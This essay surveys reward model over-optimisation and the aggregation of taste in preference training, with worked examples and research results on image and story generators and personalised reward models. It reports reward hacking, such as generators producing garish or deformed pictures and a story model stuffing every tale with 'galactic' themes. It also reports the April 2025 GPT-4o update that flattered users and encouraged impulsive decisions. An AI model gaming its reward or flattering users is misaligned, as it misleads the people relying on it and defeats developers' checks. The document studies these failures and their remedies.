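Random errors in the scores would slow progress without reversing it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens if each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve:

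expected lead in quality = lead in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, a translation that scores 4 points above average will be about 2 points better than average. Picking higher-scoring translations still improves quality, but by only about half the difference in scores.

Quality falls only if some of the reward model's errors grow as the outputs become more extreme. Suppose people who compare two ordinary photographs tend to choose the more colourful one. A reward model can fit their votes with the rule that more colour is better. The data doesn't show where that rule stops being true, because the voters never saw photographs with unnaturally bright colours, such as a fluorescent lawn.

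### The over-optimisation curves

Measuring the decline with human votes would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

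They tried two ways of optimising. The first, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model as it is, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, following these curves:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's score is set to zero. The
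 size of the early gains depends on a, and how fast over-optimisation cancels them depends on b. Both values depend on the reward model. Under best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of 5.9, or a d of 2.4.

This example for reinforcement learning assumes that a = 1 and b = 0.5. Gao and colleagues found that the small reward models' own scores eventually rose in a roughly straight line, so the example also assumes that the score rises by 1.5 for every unit of d.

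| d | KL divergence | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.0 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 9.0 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 64 | 12.0 | −0.32 |

Quality peaks at a d of about 2.7. From there, the reward model's score nearly triples while the answers become worse than the starting model's, so a developer who watched only the third column would mistake the decline for steady progress.

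The researchers chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results well for samples of up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, though going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. Larger policies gained less from the training, but their quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of smaller ones.

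DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the win rate at a given divergence but did not prevent the decline.

These experiments leave out much of what makes taste difficult. The prompts were general instructions, and the gold model always ranked a pair the same way, whereas people disagree and change their minds. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of votes. A developer with 10,000 votes therefore can't use their curves to work out how far the policy can safely move.

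### More accurate judges, worse policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether a more accurate reward model would solve this problem in story writing. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories from LitBench, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They used it to relabel a further set of story pairs, then trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those pairs.

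Half of these judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story, and half chose immediately. The team then trained policies with an online version of DPO, in which each policy wrote two new stories per prompt, a small judge picked the winner, and the policy trained on that choice.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the judges that answered straight away did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the gold judge gave a higher peak rating to the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more between their best and final checkpoints, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60 for the others. At a gap of 130 points, the gold judge would choose the best checkpoint's stories about 68% of the time.

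The same reversal appeared between two checkpoints of a single reasoning judge. The judge matched 79.2% of the gold labels after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, yet the 250-step version trained the better policy. Accuracy on a fixed set of human stories evidently doesn't measure something important, perhaps how the judge handles the odd stories that a policy writes late in training.

A judge's size predicted the trained policy's rating better than the judge's accuracy did. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answered straight away, the average rating of the five best checkpoints rose from 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' findings for larger reward models.

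The judges that reasoned were also trained differently, with GRPO rather than imitation, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A larger doubt is that the gold judge may share the preferences of the judges it favoured, since it is also a Qwen model that answers without reasoning. A different Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose those from the policies trained without reasoning 42 times, which is inconclusive. In one setting, few readers would consider such a policy's highest-rated checkpoint a success, because 94% of its stories opened with the same line.

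### Over-saturated colours and deformed limbs

The decline is easier to see in generated images. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained an open image generator called Janus-Pro on different rewards. With the preference model HPSv2, the pictures became vivid and then unrealistically saturated. With an object detector, they became simple scenes centred on the requested objects. A vision-language model that checked pictures against the prompt had much the same effect. Each reward mostly raised the scores closest to it and lowered others.

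Training on each reward also produced deformed pictures, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Training on HPSv2 and the object detector together gave steadier gains but didn't remove the deformities or the garish colours.

The team then tested whether the rewards could detect this damage, using 202 pairs of pictures, each with one undamaged and one damaged picture for the same prompt. HPSv2 gave the undamaged picture the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is close to guessing. LAION's aesthetic predictor did so in 42% of pairs, and ImageReward, the best of the existing reward models, in 68%. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, presumably because a chair with a twisted leg is still recognisable as a chair. Training on rewards like these does little to discourage deformities.

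### Unrequested people and a drift to anime

Different reward models lead to different faults. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from an image generator and used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They kept PickScore out of the training as an independent check. Both scores rose at first. Later PickScore levelled off or fell, and the generator began to add people that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Liu and colleagues noticed that their reward model tended to give higher scores to pictures with people. The generator also drifted towards anime unless the prompt asked for a photograph.

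Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *DiT-Reward*. They trained the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, once against HPSv3, a reward model built on a vision-language model, and once against their own DiT-Reward, which is built on an image generator. Both reward models had learned from the same mixture of votes. In the DiT-Reward run, the reward model's score for the generator's pictures rose from −0.94 to 5.06, and it was still rising after the scores from two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had peaked.

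Visible reward hacking appeared at around step 1,020 in both runs. Faces and objects turned rigidly towards the viewer, invented details accumulated, and the pictures followed the prompt less closely. HPSv3 pushed the generator towards strong contrast and saturated colour, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours and stray faces. Both reward models were trained on the same votes, so these differences must come from how each model was built and what it had learned before it was trained on the votes.

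The HPSv3 run may not have improved the generator's pictures. GPT-5 gave the run's pictures an average of 7.18 over 18 checkpoints, slightly below the 7.29 it gave the untrained generator's. Gemini scored the run's pictures slightly higher, at 6.61 against 6.53.

### Older reward models and detailed pictures

Generators can also outgrow a reward model. Several older ones start from CLIP or the similar model BLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that such models penalise detail the prompt doesn't mention. They approximate the CLIP score as:

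information shared by picture and prompt / √(information in prompt × information in picture)

Suppose a short prompt contains 4 units of information and a plain picture contains 9, including all 4 from the prompt. The score is 4/√36, or 0.67. If adding texture, atmosphere and a proper background brings the picture to 16 units, the score drops to 4/√64, or 0.5, although the picture still shows everything the prompt asked for.

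The measured effect is much smaller. Ba and colleagues used a language model to add detail to short prompts, made pictures from both versions with the same generator, and scored them all against the short prompts. With the detailed prompts, the average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and the average ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914, while PickScore and HPSv2 barely changed. Older reward models don't always score plain pictures higher. When the detailed picture came from a much newer generator than the other picture, PickScore ranked it first at least 75% of the time.

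But even a slight bias can matter in training. When Ba and colleagues trained a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on CLIP scores alone, its score on the GenEval test of objects, colours and positions fell from 0.69 to 0.13. They trained another version on their own reward model, which scores the picture without using the prompt. Ten annotators preferred this version to the original for 71% of 300 prompts, and to a version trained with PickScore for 62%.

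A reward model can also fail because its preference data came from older generators. PickScore's voters mostly compared pictures from early generators, whose main problem was often failing to follow the prompt. A reward that improved those generators may do little for a newer one, or make it worse, even without a long training run.

### The galactic stories

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports over-optimisation in fiction. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps to write stories, using LitBench's Bradley-Terry reward model. A separate language model, GLM 5.2, marked the stories from each checkpoint on 22 criteria, giving a score out of 100.

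The reward kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The stories also grew longer, with extra epilogues and increasingly cosmic stakes. Before writing each story, the model reasons in text that the reward model never scores. The share of these reasoning texts that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the votes came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

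A single pairwise vote is unlikely to reveal this, because a reader who compares two stories about galactic empires can pick the better one but cannot know that all the other stories have galactic empires too.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The standard defence is the KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty limited that movement but did not improve the score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

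The evidence from images is similar. Yang and colleagues used a KL penalty in both runs, but the visible faults still appeared. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty, tighter limits on each update and some ordinary training on real pictures all delayed the faults.

A strong penalty can also limit improvement. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β, the DPO parameter that controls how closely the policy is held to the starting model. The policy with the weakest setting reached a peak rating of 1122 from the gold judge, and the one with the strongest setting reached about 378. With a gap that large, the judge would almost always choose the stories from the weakest setting. These runs lasted only 260 steps and may have ended before the decline began. Even so, a developer who sets the penalty high to be safe could give up most of the available improvement.

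Early stopping keeps the best checkpoint, which would have saved the galactic story writer about 4 points. But the reward score doesn't show which checkpoint is best. A second AI judge can help, though it may have the same weaknesses as the reward model. Human votes are safer, and about 65 are usually enough to pick the better of two checkpoints, even if people prefer its stories only 60% of the time.

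### Combining reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and can, for example, use the lowest score. Suppose HPSv3 gives an over-saturated picture 9 and DiT-Reward gives it 4, while both give an ordinary picture 6. The ensemble then scores the ordinary picture higher, at 6 against 4. But if both models give a rigid, front-facing portrait 8, its ensemble score is also 8.

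An ensemble can therefore cancel only the errors that its members don't share. Hong and colleagues' combination of HPSv2 with an object detector had this limit because both were poor at spotting deformed limbs. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on language models by Eisenstein and colleagues, *Helping or Herding?*, which similarly concludes that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

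### Detecting known faults

If the reward model can't detect a fault, a developer can add a separate check that does, as Ban and colleagues did with their vetoes for garbled text and misplaced realism. Hong and colleagues detected artefacts by asking a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model whether a picture contained unrealistic ones. They used about 200 labelled pictures to refine the wording of the question automatically. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no".

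The detector scored 80% on the 202 pairs, compared with HPSv2's 53%. The 80% figure is too high if the pictures used to refine the question overlap with those pairs. The effect on training is better evidence. The table gives GPT-4o's marks, between 0 and 1, for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

| Rewards used in training | Matches the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
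| None (original model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 and object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPSv2 and artefact detector | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

HPSv2 alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. Adding the artefact detector raised realism well above the original model's but removed most of the aesthetic gain. Some of that gain may have come from the excess colour. On the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version, HPSv2 alone also improved realism, from 0.36 to 0.45, and adding the artefact detector raised it to 0.58. No people judged these pictures.

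### Writing penalties during training

A detector has to wait until someone notices a fault. Baldo and colleagues automate that step with a method they call Dynalize.

1. Every five training steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 of the policy's latest stories along with their reward scores.
2. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and describes at most one new habit as a penalty.
3. A smaller language model checks every new story against the current list of penalties.
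4. Each penalty that applies takes 0.5 off the story's reward.
5. Penalties that no longer apply to any story drop off the list.

Suppose the reward model gives a sprawling space epic 12.0 and a more modest story 11.3. The epic incurs two penalties that lower its reward to 11.0, while the modest story incurs none, so training now favours the modest story.

In 200 steps, the method found 15 bad habits in the stories. The penalised habits included stakes that grow to a cosmic scale, sceptics who give up their whole position after a short speech, and twists which reveal that the hero's worst act secretly saved lives.

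| Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model and penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the penalties, even the final score was higher than the best score from training with the reward model alone, so early stopping could not have matched it. However, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and marked the stories, so some of the improvement may reflect its own preferences. When the team also tried the method on a model that replies to counselling clients, two other AI judges confirmed the improvement. The researchers report no such check for the stories and no test with readers.

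Dynalize can only react to habits that already appear in the policy's writing. It also needs a language model that can recognise bad writing, and AI judges are often too lenient to do this.

### Fresh votes on new outputs

The most direct remedy is to ask people to judge the policy's latest outputs, so that the reward model learns to score the kind of output the policy now produces. RIVAL and Asghari and colleagues both kept retraining the reward model on the policy's newest outputs, which worked better than training it once at the start. In both projects, though, models replaced the human voters.

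Retraining the reward model once is not enough. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs from their counselling model's replies, in which the winner had none of the bad habits that Dynalize had found and the loser had at least one. They retrained the reward model on these pairs and its original 30,000 or so examples, then used it to train a new policy. The new policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of its bad habits were new. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons had barely changed, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%, so that test did not reveal either the old weaknesses or the new ones.

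The experiment corrected the reward model and then kept it fixed for a whole training run. Repeated rounds of human votes might work better, because each round would expose the latest exploit before it spread. They would also cost more, and voters would need to see enough of the policy's outputs to notice recurring patterns.

### When the users themselves prefer the wrong thing

This problem affected ChatGPT, which has a huge number of users, in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

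The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

The usual checks didn't stop the release. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

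The galactic stories came from a reward model that misjudged unfamiliar text. Here the ratings may have been accurate, in that people did like the answers when they read them. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Collecting new votes would not have fixed this, because the user trial was in effect a new vote on the new outputs, and the flattering model did well in it. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and that it will give more weight to the people who test the model by hand.

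## Whose taste does a pooled reward represent?

Even a reward model that predicted every vote total correctly would combine many people's preferences into one score. If those people want different things, the highest-scoring output can be nobody's favourite.

Suppose half the people rating three pictures love A and dislike B, the other half love B and dislike A, and everyone quite likes C. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the pictures are worth this much to them:

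| Picture | Value to the first half | Value to the second half | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When C appears next to A, the first half choose C with probability sigmoid(1 − 2), or 27%, and the second half with probability sigmoid(1 + 2), or 95%. C therefore wins about 61% of the votes against A. It wins the same share against B, and A and B tie. The pooled reward, a single score fitted to everyone's votes, is 0.45 higher for C than for either A or B.

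These totals would be the same if everyone shared one mild preference for C, so a developer who sees only the totals can't tell that A and B each have devoted fans. Training then magnifies C's small lead. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β at 0.1, a generator that initially made the three pictures equally often would end up making C 98% of the time.

C is a sensible choice if the generator must show one picture to a stranger, because it is worth 1 on average and the others average 0. But everyone could have a picture worth 2 if the developer knew which half they belonged to, or showed them both A and B and let them pick.

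### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when a Bradley-Terry reward model pools people with different preferences, it ranks outputs by Borda count, provided there are unlimited votes and every pair is equally likely to come up. An output's Borda count is its average chance of beating the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. In the example, C averages 61%, and A and B average 44% each.

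This rule favours outputs that few people rank last. Suppose 51% of readers rank three translations X, Y, Z from best to worst, 39% rank them Y, Z, X, and 10% rank them Z, Y, X. A majority would choose X over either rival, by 51% to 49%. But Y beats Z by 90% to 10%, so Y has an average win rate of 69.5% against 51% for X and gets the top pooled score. Without Z in the data, X would have come first. The ranking of two translations can therefore depend on what else people compared them with.

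A pooled score ranks outputs by how much people value them on average if people's tastes vary around the average in the same way for every output. The ranking can be wrong when a minority cares a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 point worse for 80% of users and 10 points better for the other 20%. Mentioning it raises the average value by 1.2 points, but the pooled score ranks answers without it higher because most users prefer them.

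No method can always recover average values from comparisons alone, because a vote doesn't directly record how strongly the voter feels. In the three-picture example, the votes still reflected some of that strength, because people with a weak preference vote less consistently. If everyone always chose the picture they valued more, A, B and C would all tie. Borda voting also gives raters a reason to vote dishonestly, for instance against their favourite's strongest rival even when they like that rival.

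As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores, as HPSv3 does. They expect the range to be wide where people's standards conflict. They tested this on Anthropic's early chatbot data, in which some votes favoured the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. With one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness votes, 77% for the harmlessness votes and only 53% for the two together. The method detected the conflict without labels showing which standard each vote used.

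In another version, they scored each answer by the bottom of its range. This version rated a harmful answer above a safe one in 13% of test cases, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model, and was only two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. For taste, the same caution could backfire by favouring the compromise, C, even more. In the example, the lowest value anyone gives A or B is −2, while C's lowest is 1.

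### The "AI look"

In 2025 Krea and Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Krea, an image generator designed to avoid the "AI look". Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* lists the signs of this look, including waxy skin, over-smooth textures and generic compositions. Krea blamed the look partly on pooled preferences. Its example was one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who prefers minimalist drawings. A developer could please either user, but a model trained on both users' votes may lean too little towards either style to satisfy anyone.

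*Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) summarises Krea's finding that mixing tastes led to simple symmetrical compositions and softened textures. LoRA AI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details* reports that Krea considers large and varied data helpful for goals with a right answer, such as lettering, anatomy and following the prompt, but "almost adversarial" for aesthetics.

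Krea therefore collected its own votes to fit a clear artistic direction, using annotators who knew the model's strengths and weaknesses well. It found that fewer than a million carefully chosen images were enough for this stage of training. Lee and colleagues call general aesthetic rewards "inherently subjective" in discussing Krea 2, for which the company again relied on its own people for human votes.

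The result pleased people outside Krea too. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the model beat earlier open generators in human preference tests and matched the closed FLUX1.1 [pro]. But this doesn't show that pooling causes the AI look. Krea started from an unusually raw model and trained it on hand-picked pictures. The public votes that gave Krea bland results may also have been older or less careful than the votes it collected itself. A fair test would be to train the same generator twice, once on votes from people who share a taste and once on equally careful votes from people who don't. Krea hasn't published such a comparison.

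### Requests for unconventional pictures

Some of the best evidence that pooled rewards penalise minority tastes comes from Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary picture captions to request effects that reward models usually mark down, such as harsh darkness, clashing colours or blur. Image generators then made one picture from each version of the caption. The researchers tested whether a reward model, given the rewritten caption, would score the picture that fitted it above the conventional one.

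They also ran a more controlled test with faces. Google's image generator Nano Banana made pictures of happy people, then changed only the emotion, to anger, fear or sadness. The table shows how often each model chose the picture that matched the prompt. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Unconventional pictures | Angry faces | Frightened faces | Sad faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
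| BLIP (no preference training) | 97% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| HPSv3 | 38% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

ImageReward starts from BLIP, so its lower scores suggest that preference training caused the problem, rather than a failure to understand the prompts. HPSv3 has a different and much more capable backbone, which Guo and colleagues didn't test by itself. In the first test, a vision-language model chose which picture fitted the prompt, but its choices agreed closely with people's.

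The bias was just as clear with real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs that deliberately used blur, grain, extreme exposure or similar effects, and compared each with a clean generated picture of the same content. Although the prompt asked for the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average. Under the basic Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large implies over 99% of people would choose the clean picture.

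Guo and colleagues also point out that HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while attractive AI pictures can reach 10 to 15. This is weaker evidence, because Bradley-Terry scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

Generators can pick up the same bias. DanceFlux is a version of the open generator FLUX.1 trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. For about 64% of the unconventional prompts, its picture fitted the request no better than the one it made from the ordinary caption. It also drew happy faces well on request but often failed at angry, frightened or sad ones. FLUX.1 Krea followed the unconventional prompts best of the FLUX.1 versions tested. This is consistent with Krea's case for opinionated data, but FLUX.1 Krea was also trained from a rawer model, which could be the reason.

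Guo and colleagues trace part of the problem to the votes behind HPSv3. Nearly 89% of the annotators were aged 18 to 40. A taste for unconventional pictures would mostly appear in the pairs that Ma and colleagues discarded for lack of agreement.

Developers can reply that most people want a conventionally attractive picture unless they ask for something else. Guo and colleagues accept this default, provided the model still follows explicit requests, and say that Nano Banana does both. Their tests therefore mainly show a failure to follow instructions. A separate reward for following the prompt, like the checklists that Ban and colleagues used, might fix much of that failure, but the default would still reflect the same people's taste.

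### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

Ordinary readers can also prefer work that a critic would consider poor. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked non-experts to rate poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT. According to Nature Asia, 696 people scored the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who didn't know who wrote the poems gave the AI poems higher marks.

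Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and easier to understand, and that readers may have mistaken the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) took a different view of the AI poems in a reply titled *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*.

A reward model trained on these readers' ratings would probably favour simple poems, and more ratings from similar readers wouldn't change that. Whether this is a fault depends on the product. An app that writes birthday verses could reasonably use these ratings, but a tool for poets would need other raters. The choice of raters also mattered for free translations, which crowd workers and professionals judged differently.

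The study also found that people who believed a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 qualities, whether or not AI had written it. A reward model is given only the poem, so if raters have different beliefs about who wrote the poems, the pooled score mixes those beliefs with their taste.

### How much taste people share

The case for a pooled reward is strongest if people mostly agree. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated pictures from roughly 200 people, with 15 people rating each picture. In a test on a group of 27 people, the pooled score from HPSv3 predicted individual preferences nearly as well as the group's. It identified which of two pictures a given person had rated higher in 64.3% of cases, and which had the higher average rating in 67.7%.

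Many of the remaining errors involve pairs that a person rated almost equally. When Maerten and colleagues left out these pairs, the accuracy of their personalised model rose to nearly 80%, and HPSv3's rose almost as much.

*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) used 477 paintings that five people had each rated from 0 to 10 for beauty and for how much they liked them. A small neural network learned from about 140 paintings at a time and predicted the ratings of 99 others. The table gives the correlation between its predictions and the real ratings, where 1 would be perfect.

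| Ratings | Predicting the average of all five raters | Predicting one rater, from that rater's other ratings | Predicting one rater, from the other four raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, abstract paintings | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Liking, abstract paintings | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Beauty, representational paintings | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Liking, representational paintings | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

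When people judged the beauty of representational paintings, mostly landscapes, other people's ratings predicted a person's judgement better than that person's own ratings did. The average of four people's ratings contains less random variation than one person's, and here that apparently mattered more than any difference in taste. For abstract paintings, a person's own ratings predicted their judgement better.

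Individuals' ratings were much harder to predict than the average rating, but this doesn't prove that their tastes are very different, because averaging five ratings also removes much of the randomness in each one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having people rate some pictures twice. If people agree with their own earlier ratings much more than with one another's, the difference is probably due to taste.

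### One curator's taste

A developer can avoid pooling by training on one person's judgement. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes an open reproduction of a project by Surya Narreddi. In it, a language model writes a program of about 150 lines that paints a hibiscus in simulated watercolour.

The article's author defined good painting by rating pictures that four other AI models had made in the same way and keeping 178 of them in two tiers, "love" and "okay". During training, a vision-language model compares each new painting with four from this collection, two from each tier. The share it wins is one part of the reward, and HPSv3's score is another. The author tried three weightings of these two parts, leaving a tenth of the reward for basic checks and program length.

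| Weight on the curated collection | Weight on HPSv3 | Training steps | Average reward, first third of training | Average reward, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 110 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 60% | 110 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| none | 90% | 60 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The rewards measure different things, so their scores can't show which run produced the best paintings. Comparing what improved in each run is more informative. With HPSv3 alone, about three quarters of the gain came from bad paintings becoming rare, and the good ones barely improved. With the curated collection in the reward, the good paintings also scored higher as training went on, and the model covered about twice as much of the paper with paint.

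The author liked the results of the first run best and found them the most varied. But nobody judged the paintings blind, and the run with HPSv3 alone was much shorter. The reward only partly represented the curator's taste. The curator chose the paintings to beat and described what to look for, but the vision-language model decided whether a new painting was better, and the reward was the same for beating an "okay" painting as for beating a "love" one.

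One person can supply this much data in an afternoon, but it covers only one flower, and a model that paints many subjects would need a wider collection. With a single curator, it is also clear whose taste the model follows. That suits an artist or a design studio, but a public product would need to offer something to people who dislike the curator's choices.

### Separate models for groups

A developer could also train a separate reward model for each group of people with similar tastes, which is a middle option between relying on one curator and pooling everyone's judgements. In the three-picture example, training a model for each half would put A first for one half and B first for the other.

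Maerten and colleagues averaged their model's profiles of the people in each age group and used each average to steer an image generator. Pictures steered towards younger people's taste had more saturated colours. Maerten and colleagues conclude that when pooled reward models favour saturated pictures, they reflect the tastes of whichever raters dominate the data. HPSv3's annotators were mostly young, which fits that explanation. However, the age comparison rests on example pictures, and the researchers did not test whether people of different ages preferred their own group's version.

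Age may also be a poor way to divide people, since two 25-year-olds can disagree as much as the two halves of the example. The method from Siththaranjan and colleagues can be used to test a split. If the split separates real differences in taste, the outputs should explain more of the variation in scores within each group than in the pooled data, as happened with helpfulness and harmlessness.

Each group needs enough votes to train its own reward model. Gao and colleagues' small reward models were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so each group probably needs at least several thousand votes. Ban and colleagues' generator had made most of its gains by 100,000 votes, and collecting that many for each of ten groups would take a million. Groups could share a reward model already trained on everyone's votes, which should reduce the number needed, but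 a small group with unusual tastes would still be the hardest to serve.

### Personal reward models

A personal reward model predicts what one person will like. Bethi and colleagues conclude that their 140 or so examples per rater were far too few to train one from scratch, and they suggest that it would probably take orders of magnitude more.

Maerten and colleagues need less data from each person because their model also learns from other people. It takes in the picture, the prompt, facts about the person such as age and gender, and a list of numbers, learned during training, that represents the person's taste. A new user rates 15 pictures. The model then finds the five people in its training data whose liked pictures are most similar to the new user's, and blends their numbers to represent the new user's taste.

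With these profiles, the model predicted new users' choices 66.3% of the time, two percentage points above HPSv3. Some of that lead may not come from personalisation, because the model had also trained on pictures and ratings of the same kind as the test set. Pairs on which two people disagreed are a clearer test. A pooled score makes the same prediction for both people, so it is always wrong about one of them and gets exactly 50%. The personal model got 55.2% for new users and 61.4% for people in its training data, who had supplied about 320 ratings each on average. It therefore learned a little about a person's taste from fifteen ratings and more from a few hundred.

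To use these predictions, Maerten and colleagues left the image generator unchanged and had a language model rewrite the prompt. In each of up to five rounds, the language model wrote 20 versions, FLUX.2-dev generated an image from each, and the version with the highest predicted rating became the starting point for the next round. Participants then compared images for 18 prompts without knowing how the images had been made. The personal versions were based on six people's profiles.

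| Picture | Elo score | Win rate against the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer's own taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Tuned to another participant's taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Original | 1016 | 50% |
| Tuned to HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Tuned to Q-Align, another pooled scorer | 922 | 37% |

Pictures tuned to someone else's taste also beat the originals, so nearly half of the 49-point gain came from qualities that the participants all liked. People would choose the version tuned to their own taste over one tuned to another person's about 54% of the time. That benefit is small, and it might be smaller for a newcomer with 15 ratings, because the six participants had each supplied plenty of training data.

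The poor results for HPSv3 and Q-Align are weaker evidence against pooling. The search optimised hard for a single score without checking whether the pictures still followed the prompt, so over-optimisation could explain why they got worse. The pooled scorers were also trained on different data.

The approaches ask for very different amounts of a person's time. Participants in a small survey by Bethi and colleagues took about 27 seconds to rate a painting, which gives these rough estimates:

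| Approach | Ratings from the person | Time | Data from other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One curator (watercolours) | at least 178 | 80 minutes or more | the votes behind HPSv3 |
| Personal model from scratch | about 140, which was too few | about an hour | none |
| Personal model for a new user | 15 | 7 minutes | about 50,000 ratings, plus two older datasets |
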